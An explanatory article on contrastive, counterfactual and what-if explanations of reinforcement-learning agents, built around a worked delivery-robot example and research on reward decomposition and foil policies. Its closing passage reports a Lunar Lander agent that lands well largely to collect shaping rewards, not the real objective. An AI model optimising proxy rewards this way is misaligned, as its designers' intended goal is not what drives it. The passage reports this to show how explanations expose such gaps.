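# Contrastive, counterfactual and what-if explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

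## What do "why not?" and "what if?" ask of a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without being given the right answers. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a numerical score, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, drive cars and control robots, and some are working on agents that would plan medical treatment. Most of these agents now choose their actions with a neural network, and inspecting the network's many numerical weights reveals very little about why the agent acted as it did.

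People who watch a reinforcement-learning agent often want to know about something it did not do. If they ask why it did not act otherwise, the answer is a contrastive explanation. If they ask what would have to change for it to act otherwise, the answer is a counterfactual explanation. If they ask what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, the answer is a what-if explanation. All three belong to the field of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

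### States, rewards and values

A state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose its action. For a robot, it might include the position, battery level and temperature; for an agent that plays a video game, it is usually the image on the screen. The state space is the set of all possible states. In each state the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number that can be negative. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent varies its choice.

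The agent's aim is a large total of rewards over time, so a costly step now can be worth taking for the sake of what follows. The usual total, the return, gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and r₂ is the one after it. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts as 8.1.

The quantity that matters most for explanations is the action value, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of these values needs no further plan, because in each state it can simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds the estimates from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just met with:

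Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

In this rule, r is the reward just received and s′ is the state the agent has reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

### A robot, a bridge and a road

For example, a delivery robot can reach an address on a frosty morning by a short icy bridge or a long road. A slip carries a penalty of 10. The probability of a slip is 0.3 on the bridge and 0.1 on the road, so the expected penalty for slipping is 3 by the bridge and 1 by the road. Time, energy and wear also carry penalties. The trip is short, so the discount factor γ can stay at 1 and the components add up.

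| Part of the expected reward | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −5 |
| Slips | −3 | −1 |
| Energy | −0.8 | −1 |
| Wear | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total (the action value) | −8.8 | −7.5 |

The robot takes the road, which has the higher action value. The example is invented and far smaller than the problems people train agents to solve, but a reader can check every figure by hand.

These totals are averages that no single trip matches. If time, energy and wear stay fixed and the robot slips at most once, a bridge crossing totals −5.8 without a slip and −15.8 with one. If the robot, while still learning, had estimated the bridge's total at −6 and then slipped there, Q-learning with α at 0.1 would move the estimate a tenth of the way from −6 to −15.8, to −6.98. The estimate would settle around −8.8 only after many crossings, some with slips and some without.

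### Three questions about one choice

When someone asks "Why did the robot take the road and not the bridge?", the road is the fact, or what happened, and the bridge is the foil, or the alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A contrastive explanation cites the differences between fact and foil and leaves out whatever they share. Here the road gains 2 on expected slips and 0.5 on wear but loses 1 on time and 0.2 on energy, which puts it 1.3 ahead of the bridge. The robot also had a parcel to deliver, but that doesn't explain the choice because it is true of both routes.

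The answer to "What would have to differ for the robot to take the bridge?" is a different state, with the same agent and policy. A dry bridge is one answer, because without slips the bridge is worth −5.8, which is better than the road's −7.5. If the robot's state records only whether there is ice, "dry" is the smallest change available. If the state holds the slip probability as a number, a smaller change is enough. The robot takes the bridge if the bridge's slip probability falls below 0.17, or if the road's rises from 0.1 to above 0.23. Both changes come to 0.13, so their size gives no reason to tell the questioner about one rather than the other.

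The answer to "What would have happened on the bridge?" is a course of events. On average, the robot would have done worse there, with a return of −8.8. Seven times in ten, though, it would have crossed without slipping, for a return of −5.8, which is better than the −6.5 from even a clean trip by road. A questioner who sees only one imagined crossing, in which the robot doesn't slip, may well conclude that it chose badly, although it chose the road because of the risk of slipping. Miller groups what-if questions with "how" questions because they require simulating a changed situation. A contrastive answer often needs the same simulation, since comparing two routes requires some estimate of where each leads, but it gives the questioner a reason rather than a course of events.

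Questioners seldom name the foil. "Why did the robot take the road?" may mean "rather than the bridge" or "rather than wait for the thaw". Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because the money was there. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. They gave fifteen short scenes to 200 participants in four groups. One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the real event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead tracked the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectations of what could happen next. Language models were less reliable at the task. GPT-5.2's most frequent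 choice matched the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 scenes, and Llama-3.1-70B's matched in 12. A program that has to guess the foil will sometimes answer the wrong question, so it seems safer to let the person name it.

Sometimes the alternative actually happened. A customer who asks why the robot came by the road today when it came by the bridge yesterday needs to know what changed between the two days. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes this form, "why P but Q?", in which both events took place, from "why P rather than Q?", in which the foil is hypothetical.

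### From loan applications to states and actions

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) were thinking of people affected by automated decisions, such as a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. They define the explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a specified other score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change in the input that alters the output.

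A counterfactual explanation doesn't reveal how the model works inside, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. If a model gave higher credit scores to people born under Capricorn, a different birthday would be a correct counterfactual explanation of a person's score, however little birthdays have to do with repaying debts. Wachter and colleagues also caution that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one. In cases like the robot's tie between a better bridge and a worse road, a person may learn more from seeing several different changes.

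The definition carries over to reinforcement learning if state features replace the variables and the chosen action replaces the score. For an agent that takes action a in state s, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) looks for the state s′ closest to s in which the policy picks a different action, a′. Formally, it minimises d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′, where π is the policy and d is a measure of distance. In one example, from the video game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right if a single enemy is removed from the screen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition, a similar state with a different action, and reports that researchers have so far applied the idea only in simplified settings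 such as Atari games and gridworlds (small boards of squares).

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, think the transfer from supervised learning is too direct. Unlike a loan application, which stands alone, an agent's state results from earlier actions and leads to later ones. They describe an agent on a small board that has to pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour, while some squares are icy and carry a small chance of a large penalty. If the agent steps right, it may be because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is far away in that direction, or because it prioritises speed over avoiding the ice. An explanation that cites only the features of the present state may miss all of these reasons.

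As defenders of the narrow definition can point out, the policy is mathematically a function of the state, so anything that changes the agent's action, short of retraining, must appear in the state, including whether the agent holds a key. But a list of altered features can be complete and still leave out that the agent was heading for a lock, so it does little to help the person who asked.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore widen both halves of the definition. The thing changed may be a feature of the state, the agent's goal, its objective (how it weighs, say, speed against safety), an outside event, or an expectation, meaning a law or social convention that binds the agent. They adapt this list from a causal model by Dazeley and colleagues. The thing explained may be a single action, a plan or a whole policy, which makes fifteen combinations. Here are the five possible changes for the robot's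 single choice.

| What changes | The robot would have taken the bridge if … |
|---|---|
| Features | the bridge had been dry |
| Goal | it had been heading for a charging point at the far end of the bridge |
| Objective | a slip had counted for less than 3.5 instead of 10 |
| Event | a fallen tree had blocked the road |
| Expectation | the town had wanted robots off the road during the school run |

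Any of these could also explain a plan, such as the route for a morning's deliveries, or a policy, such as a habit of using the bridge. Gajcin and Dusparic expect laypeople to care more about plans and policies than about single actions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why it took this route than why it turned the steering wheel slightly.

Some changes in the table take much more work to evaluate than others. A dry bridge is another input to the same policy, so an engineer can feed it in and read off the action. A lower penalty for slipping changes the reward from which the robot learned. Unless the designers made the penalty's weight an input to the policy, the robot that would have taken the bridge has a different policy, which somebody would have to train first. The same is true of a change to the goal. The scheme is therefore more useful as a guide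 to what people may want to know than as a list of what existing methods can compute. The definition still current in 2026 covers only the case where features change and a single action is explained.

### One word, several meanings

Authors use "counterfactual" for quite different things. Olson and colleagues use it for an altered state. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses it for an altered sequence of actions that differs from the observed sequence in at most k places and would have led to a better outcome. For example, a physician whose patient did not improve may want to know which few steps, taken differently, could have helped. This kind of counterfactual shows how changing the actions would have affected the patient's health, not when a policy would choose differently.

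Tsirtsis and colleagues also use "would have" in a strict sense, to mean the outcome for this patient in this course of treatment, given everything that happened in it. Suppose that the robot took the road and slipped. The Markov decision process puts the chance of a slip on the bridge at 0.3, but that figure is for bridge crossings in general. The slip on the road is evidence about conditions that morning, perhaps a worn tyre, that could also have affected the bridge crossing. Transition probabilities alone are therefore not enough to work out what would have happened on the bridge. That requires a causal model that carries the chance factors of the real episode over into the imagined one, and the result is a causal counterfactual about an individual case.

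Writers on contrastive explanation have added further senses of "counterfactual". *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) reserves the word for explanations of which past events would have brought the foil about. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) applies it to any contrastive explanation whose contrast case did not occur. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), who work on a rule-based program that schedules nurses in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use it for the opposite of the event in the question. If the question is why a vehicle drove down road A, the counterfactual is that it did not. Miller had already noted in 2017 that authors used the word both for imagining that a cause was absent and for imagining a different outcome. He kept "counterfactual" for the absent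 cause and used "foil" for the outcome that the questioner expected.

From here on, a contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing the differences between fact and foil. A counterfactual state is a state, usually close to the real one, in which the same agent would choose a different action. A what-if trajectory is the course of events that follows when someone replaces one or more of the agent's actions, or its whole policy. The altered action sequences of Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore lead to what-if trajectories. The term "causal counterfactual" refers only to a claim about how one particular episode would have gone.

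### One decision or the whole policy

The robot example so far concerns one choice on one morning. Researchers call explanations of a single decision local and explanations of the whole policy global. Saulières divides the field into three groups: explanations of an action, of a particular sequence of interactions, and of the policy.

A one-line global explanation of the robot is that, other things being equal, it takes the bridge whenever the bridge's slip probability exceeds the road's by less than 0.07. Anyone who knows this rule can work out what the robot will do when the bridge is dry or slightly icy, or after the road thaws. But someone who knows only that the robot took the road because of the slips cannot tell what it will do when the difference in slip probability is 0.05.

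Nobody can write such a line for a network that reads camera images, so researchers use substitutes. Some train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy, usually with some loss of accuracy. Others select important states to show people. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that Gajcin and Dusparic describe, picks the states with the widest gap between the highest and lowest action values, on the reasoning that a wrong move does the most harm there. At the robot's choice of route, the gap is 1.3. Contrastive explanations can also compare whole policies. Gajcin and other colleagues ran two driving policies, one that favoured safety and one that favoured speed, collected the states where they disagreed, and described how the situations each policy preferred differed in position, heading and velocity. A counterfactual state is always local, because it shows one other situation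 in which the agent would act differently. A person who wants to learn the policy from such states has to gather a fair number of them and generalise from them without help.

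## Why are contrastive answers expected to be easy to understand?

The expectation that people will find contrastive answers easy to understand comes from philosophy and psychology. Its supporters argue that a why-question already contains a comparison, so an answer limited to that comparison is shorter and closer to what the person wants to know. They also argue that people think about computer agents much as they think about one another, so the same kind of answer should work for agents. Philosophers and psychologists have worked on the claim about why-questions for decades, but its extension to computer agents has been tested much less.

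### The hidden "rather than"

Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People answer the question by comparing the case in which the event happened with one in which it didn't, and picking out the factor that differs. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual justification is the number of lives that an island-to-island campaign would have taken. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer may be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was also necessary for the decision, but it doesn't explain why the Americans chose the bomb over conventional means, because the two countries would have been at war either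 way.

Hilton treats an explanation as part of a conversation, so it should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation: be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Merhout and Inclezan see contrast as a way to give the right amount of information and leave out what is irrelevant.

Hilton thinks that people reason differently when they explain an event than when they judge what somebody is like. Suppose that Paul helps almost everyone he knows but has hardly ever helped Linda, and today he helps her. Someone who looks for what was different will attribute today's help to something about the occasion. But they will probably still call Paul helpful, because he is what the other cases of helping have in common. If Hilton is right, this is another reason why a contrastive answer about a single action is a poor guide to an agent's general habits.

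### The Difference Condition

Lipton's Difference Condition (1990) limits which causes can answer a contrastive question. To show why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), an explanation must name something that helped cause P and that had no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* applies the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. If Monash invited him and Oxford did not, the invitation explains the choice. Lewis's wish to be somewhere he had good friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends in both places. If Oxford had invited him too, the invitation from Monash would still be a cause, but it would no longer explain the choice.

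Lipton and Lewis disagree about the case of two invitations. Lewis had proposed a looser test, which asks for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. The Monash invitation passes this test even if Oxford also invited him, because an invitation from Monash would never have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton's condition excludes the Monash invitation in this case because Oxford sent a matching one.

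Suppose the council gritted the road this morning but not the bridge. The grit helped cause the delivery robot to take the road, and the bridge had none, so the grit explains why the robot took the road rather than the bridge. If the council had gritted both, the grit would not be part of the answer. The condition also rules out differences that are not causes, such as the routes' names.

Lipton acknowledged gaps in his account. Fact and foil seldom differ in only one cause, and he did not say what an explanation needs when several differences work together or against each other. In the robot example, an answer that cites only the slips meets the Difference Condition but doesn't tell the customer that the bridge was quicker. Lipton's account is also easiest to apply when both sides of the comparison happened, as when one patient falls ill and another does not, whereas an agent's foil is usually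 an action it never took.

### A few causes in place of all of them

Many causes may remain even after a contrast has removed everything that fact and foil share. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller concludes from his survey of the social sciences that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. Contrast also helps the explainer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, takes from Lipton the point that someone who knows the difference between two cases can completely answer a contrastive question without knowing every cause, which is attractive for anyone who has to explain a neural network.

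But Miller also says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so an answer can satisfy the listener and still omit what mattered. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that brief, easy-to-follow explanations could mislead people into trusting a model more by leaving out sensitive features such as race and gender.

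Miller's claim about probabilities is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. He argues that citing a cause works better than citing a statistic, and that a statistical generalisation satisfies people only with a causal explanation. By this standard, "the bridge is icy" is a better answer than "the chance of a slip on the bridge is 0.3". But if both routes are icy, the robot's choice depends on how much more likely it is to slip on one than on the other. An answer such as "the bridge is much icier than the road" gives both the cause and the comparison.

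Explanations are also social, in Miller's account, because the explainer fits them to what he or she thinks the listener already believes. A customer who has just walked over the bridge knows about the ice but may not know how heavily the robot's designers penalised a slip.

### Which alternatives come to mind

People imagine some alternatives more readily than others. According to Miller's survey, this depends on how abnormal an event was, when it happened, whether somebody controlled or intended it, and whether social norms bear on it. In a scenario by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a man drives home by an unusual route and dies when a drugged driver runs a red light. Readers who complete a sentence beginning "if only" tend to put the man back on his usual route. Few remove the other driver, whom most people would name as the cause of the crash. People therefore often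 imagine a change that could have prevented the outcome, and what they change need not be the main cause.

Counterfactuals may also affect reasoning differently from plain causal statements. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist whose work Keane and colleagues cite in support of counterfactual explanations, argues that a counterfactual brings two possibilities to mind. A customer who hears "if the bridge had been dry, the robot would have taken it" thinks of the robot crossing a dry bridge and also of it avoiding the icy one. "The robot took the road because of the ice" brings to mind mainly what actually happened. Thinking of both possibilities should make it easier to reason back from the robot's detour to the ice. However, Keane and colleagues report that in some studies counterfactual explanations took people more effort and did not always do better than other kinds.

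A counterfactual such as "If only I had taken the bridge" is about the past, while a prefactual such as "If I take the bridge next time" is about something that may still happen. People use prefactuals to plan, and they can easily read a counterfactual as one. An applicant who hears that another $1,000 of income would have secured a loan will probably take this as advice for the next application, but the bank may have changed its model by then. An agent that is still learning may likewise have a different policy next week. A counterfactual explanation supports a plan only if the policy and the rest of the situation stay the same.

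### From people to machines

Miller's reason for applying this to machines comes from de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Their claim about what people expect is plausible, but whether software can meet that expectation depends on things that human explainers do without much thought.

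If a question doesn't state its foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, the explainer has to guess it. In the experiment by Besch and Gerstenberg, the alternatives to an event could differ in who acted, in what they did or did it to, in how they did it, or in whether anything happened at all. The event itself changed which alternative seemed relevant. In one scene, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room better than an open window. Before anything happens, a reader may expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, "why did she do that?" most likely means "rather than turn on the air conditioning". The participants chose from only three interpretations and were told to assume that the questioner knew as much as they did. The designer of an explanation program can't count on having so few interpretations or on the questioner knowing as much as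 the program.

Even a correctly guessed foil is useful only if it resembles the fact. The road and the bridge share a starting point, a parcel and a destination, so the remaining differences fit in a sentence. If the customer asks why the robot took the road rather than spending the day charging at the depot, nearly everything differs, and the contrastive answer is hardly shorter than a full description. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) make this point in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* and add that people have to keep the foil in mind while reading the explanation.

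That effort grows when the foil is a plan or a strategy, such as the whole round a dispatcher would have chosen for the robot. Narayanan and colleagues use a complete policy as the foil. Their explanation gives the agent's action where it differs from a policy the person already knows, and refers the person to the known policy everywhere else. This makes the explanation shorter when the two policies mostly agree, but the person must then recall the known policy and work out its action. In their user study, contrastive explanations had no general advantage over complete ones.

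### How much testing there has been

Most papers on counterfactual methods did not test whether people found the results easy to understand. Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation across machine learning, covering 100 distinct methods. Only 36 of the papers (31%) included a user study. Twenty-five tested a particular method on people, and seven compared one method with another. The share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

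The studies that existed were mostly favourable. Keane and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Lim and others in which "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" explanations all improved people's performance compared with no explanation. This only weakly supports contrast specifically, since plain "why" explanations helped too. In studies at the University of Ulm, people rated explanations with two or three changed features well above those with one, although many methods are designed to change as few features as possible. Numerical closeness can also mislead. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms, but makes no sense to a buyer.

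*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tests contrast more directly. The experiment studied decision support and had no reinforcement-learning agent. Participants read about fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates. A "unilateral" explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation states that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

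To predict the foil, the researchers collected choices from laypeople and fitted a scoring rule that weighed intensity, goals and preferences as those people seemed to. The foil was the highest-scoring exercise other than the one the system recommended. The researchers then compared the two exercises using weights learned from an expert's choices, kept only the differences, and had GPT-4 turn these into prose.

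The analysis covered 628 participants in five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The last five measured learning, with scores adjusted for performance on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
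| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 0.47 |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations, and their decisions during the 14 tasks were no less accurate. The gain was a modest eight percentage points, less than half a question on a five-question test. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant, so some doubt remains about how much a well-chosen foil matters. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning.

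Participants whose own choice served as the foil did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, even though the system didn't have to guess their foil. They also felt less competent and less autonomous than those who saw a predicted foil. The comparison is not quite even, however. When a participant had already chosen the recommended exercise, there was nothing to contrast, so the system gave a unilateral explanation. Everyone in this group also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which is different from asking "why not the bridge?" out of curiosity. The result is therefore weak evidence against letting people name their own foil.

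The test also measured how well people chose exercises without help, rather than whether they understood the system or could predict its next recommendation, which is often what someone wants from an explanation of an agent. The exercise task was also easy to explain. Each decision was independent, and the score was a weighted sum of qualities that people already have words for, so the researchers could find the differences by subtraction. A reinforcement-learning agent's decisions affect later ones, and a network that estimates its action values usually gives one total for each action without breaking it down into reasons.

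## How is "why this action and not that one?" answered?

If an agent chooses by action values, we can always answer that the action it took had the higher value. For the delivery robot, the road is worth −7.5 and the bridge −8.8. This doesn't help the customer, who knows that the robot always takes the highest-valued action and so could already tell that the road had the higher value. The two totals don't show how ice, time or wear contributed to them.

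In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which an agent collects fruit and can be killed by lightning. A single action value doesn't show whether the agent moved to get the fruit or to avoid the lightning. To recover these reasons, researchers have simulated the alternative action (the foil) and listed what would happen, split the action value by type of reward, and recorded which future states the value came from.

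### Turning the foil into a policy

The foil in a user's question is often a whole course of action. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, give the example of an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to a goal at the top right. Entering a forest slightly lowers its reward, while traps and a monster end the run. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. This foil covers many steps, so the method turns it into a complete policy that a computer can simulate.

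It does so by adding a bonus to the agent's own action values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the values the agent learned, and Q_I holds the bonus for the actions the user asked about. The agent then chooses from Q_f in its usual way, which gives the foil policy. At the robot's fork, the bonus for the bridge has to exceed the gap of 1.3. A bonus of 1.43, 10% more than the gap, raises the bridge's value to −7.37, and the robot takes the bridge.

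The method learns Q_I in simulation by rewarding each foil action:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(sᵢ, s_t) · [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

w(sᵢ, s_t) = exp(−(d(sᵢ, s_t) / σ)²)

Here s_t is the state in which the user asks the question, and sᵢ is a later state in the simulation. The foil action is a_f and the agent's own action is a_t. R is the ordinary reward, λ is the agent's discount factor, and λ_f is a separate discount factor for the foil. The small positive number ε sets how strongly the agent should prefer the foil action. The weight w shrinks as the distance d from the starting state grows, at a rate set by the width σ.

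The width therefore controls how long the user's preference lasts. If distance is the number of steps and σ is 2, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 after two steps, 0.02 after four and about 0.0001 after six. By then Q_f is almost the same as Q_t, and the agent follows its own policy again. This is why van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps. A narrow width suits a question about one action and a wide one a question about a route. The duration also depends on ε. If the bonus starts only 10% above the gap and the gap stays the same, the foil action loses its lead once the weight drops below 0.91, which happens within the first step when σ is 2.

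The foil discount λ_f controls how much future bonuses count in Q_I. With λ_f at 0, the agent should take the foil action wherever the bonus is still strong. With λ_f near 1, it may do something else first if this gives it more chances to take the foil action later. In the grid, it could step around an obstacle and then carry on to the right. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this approach to forcing the user's exact actions on the agent, because it shows how the agent would behave if it shared the user's preference. However, the simulated foil may differ from the one the user asked about.

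The printed formula needs two corrections to behave this way. The bracket is negative whenever the foil action earns less than the agent's own, which would make the foil even less attractive, so the two terms in the subtraction need to be swapped. Also, if λ_f is exactly 0, the whole reward is 0, so there is no bonus.

Once the foil policy exists, the method runs the agent's policy and the foil policy from the same state. This requires a transition model, either a simulator or a learned predictor of the next state. At each step the method takes the most probable next state, so each policy produces a single trajectory. It then translates the states and actions into terms such as "next to a trap" and reports everything that happens under the agent's policy but not under the foil policy.

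Suppose the agent's own route leads through the forest to the goal, and the foil route ends in a trap. The set difference contains the forest and the goal but omits the trap, which is probably what the user most needs to know about. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer a longer version, the symmetric difference, which lists what is unique to either policy and so includes the trap. The longer version seems the better default for a "why not?" question.

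Using only the most probable trajectory causes a more serious problem. Neither of the robot's most probable trips includes a slip, so the difference between them shows only that the road takes longer, uses more energy and causes less wear. The explanation would make a sound choice look like a mistake, just as a single imagined crossing would. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain, which tracks many possible next states and their probabilities, could replace the single trajectory, but their explanations use the single trajectory.

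Someone also has to translate the user's words into bonuses for particular actions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret the user's words and does without the bonuses. The agent it explains controls the water levels in four connected tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps. A user can ask what would happen if a pump stayed at a fixed voltage for a while, or if control were "more conservative". For more conservative control, the system moves the voltage only part of the way towards the agent's choice at each step. A user can also ask why the agent doesn't work like a simple on-off controller. GPT-4.1 then writes the foil policy as a short program, and the simulator runs it for the chosen period before returning control to the agent.

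GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation when given a few worked examples. The program-writing test used only ten requests, repeated seven times. Letting another language-model agent diagnose errors in the code reduced failures. However, a language model also judged whether each program did what the user had asked, so a misunderstanding shared by both models could go unnoticed.

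A user may care about a result but not know which actions would produce it. For example, an operator might ask what would happen if the agent concentrated on a single tank. Kim and colleagues leave such questions to future work because their system needs the user to specify the actions, the style of behaviour or the policy.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

Reward decomposition keeps the foil to a single action and looks inside the action values. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that many reward functions are already sums. For example, the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Normally the agent receives only the total. Under reward decomposition it receives each component c separately and learns a separate action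 value, Q_c, for each one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over all components. Two actions can be compared component by component. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences a reward difference explanation. Here is the list for the robot.

| Component | Road | Bridge | Road minus bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| Slips | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Energy | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
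| Wear | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Total | −7.5 | −8.8 | +1.3 |

These figures are averages over all possible trips, so the slips that were missing from the most probable trajectories are now the largest entry.

Four differences are easy to read, but a list of ten or more can overwhelm people. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has a positive part, MSX⁺, and a negative part, MSX⁻. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The road's disadvantages, 1 for time and 0.2 for energy, total 1.2. Its advantage on slips is 2, which exceeds that total by itself, so MSX⁺ contains only slips. A computer can find this set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages.

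The negative part shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. To find it, take the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ and subtract the smallest of them:

v = (sum of MSX⁺) − (smallest member of MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than v. The robot's MSX⁺ has only one member, so v is 2 − 2 = 0, and any single disadvantage is enough. Ties go to the larger one, which is time. The explanation reads: "The robot took the road because it expected to lose less through slips, and this outweighed the longer journey." It leaves out wear and energy, but the customer still learns that the bridge was quicker, which an answer citing only the slips would omit.

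The explanation gets longer when the choice is closer. If a slip cost 5 instead of 10, the road's advantage on slips would shrink to 1 and its overall lead to 0.3. Slips alone would no longer outweigh the total disadvantage of 1.2, so MSX⁺ would also need wear, for a sum of 1.5. Then v would be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The disadvantage on time is exactly 1, which does not exceed v, so MSX⁻ would need both time and energy. The explanation would then be as long as the full list of four components.

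The result also depends on how the designers divided the reward. If they had recorded slips as damage to the parcel (+1) and damage to the robot (+1), the robot would make the same choice, but neither reason alone would outweigh 1.2, so MSX⁺ would have to include both.

### Learning the components correctly

An earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), runs ordinary Q-learning once for each reward component and adds up the results. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the sum can be higher than the reward from any single course of action, because Q-learning estimates each component's value as if the agent pursued only that component.

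In one test, an agent moves around a grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and a treasure that ends the episode. When the HRA agent stands directly below the treasure, it walks into the wall on its right and stays there until the episode times out. The decomposed values show why. HRA predicts about the same treasure reward for walking into the wall as for going up, because the agent can still collect the treasure afterwards. But it also predicts a gold reward for walking into the wall, because the agent could then go back for the gold, whereas going up would end the episode. The agent therefore keeps putting off the treasure for gold that it never collects.

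Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, which they call decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It first finds a⁺, the action with the highest total value in the next state s′, and then moves every component towards the same future:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

The researchers prove that if the values are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. But on the treasure grid, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the error of the network version of drQ fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

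An accurate explanation can surprise the people who designed the reward. In *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a rocket, the drQ agent learned to land safely. The minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine close to the landing pad consisted mostly of speed and distance to the pad, though one would expect the crash penalty to be the main reason. Speed and distance were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning and which are not the real objective. The engineers learned from the explanation that the agent was landing well largely to earn these extra rewards, so changing them could alter its behaviour in ways that the crash penalty would not prevent.

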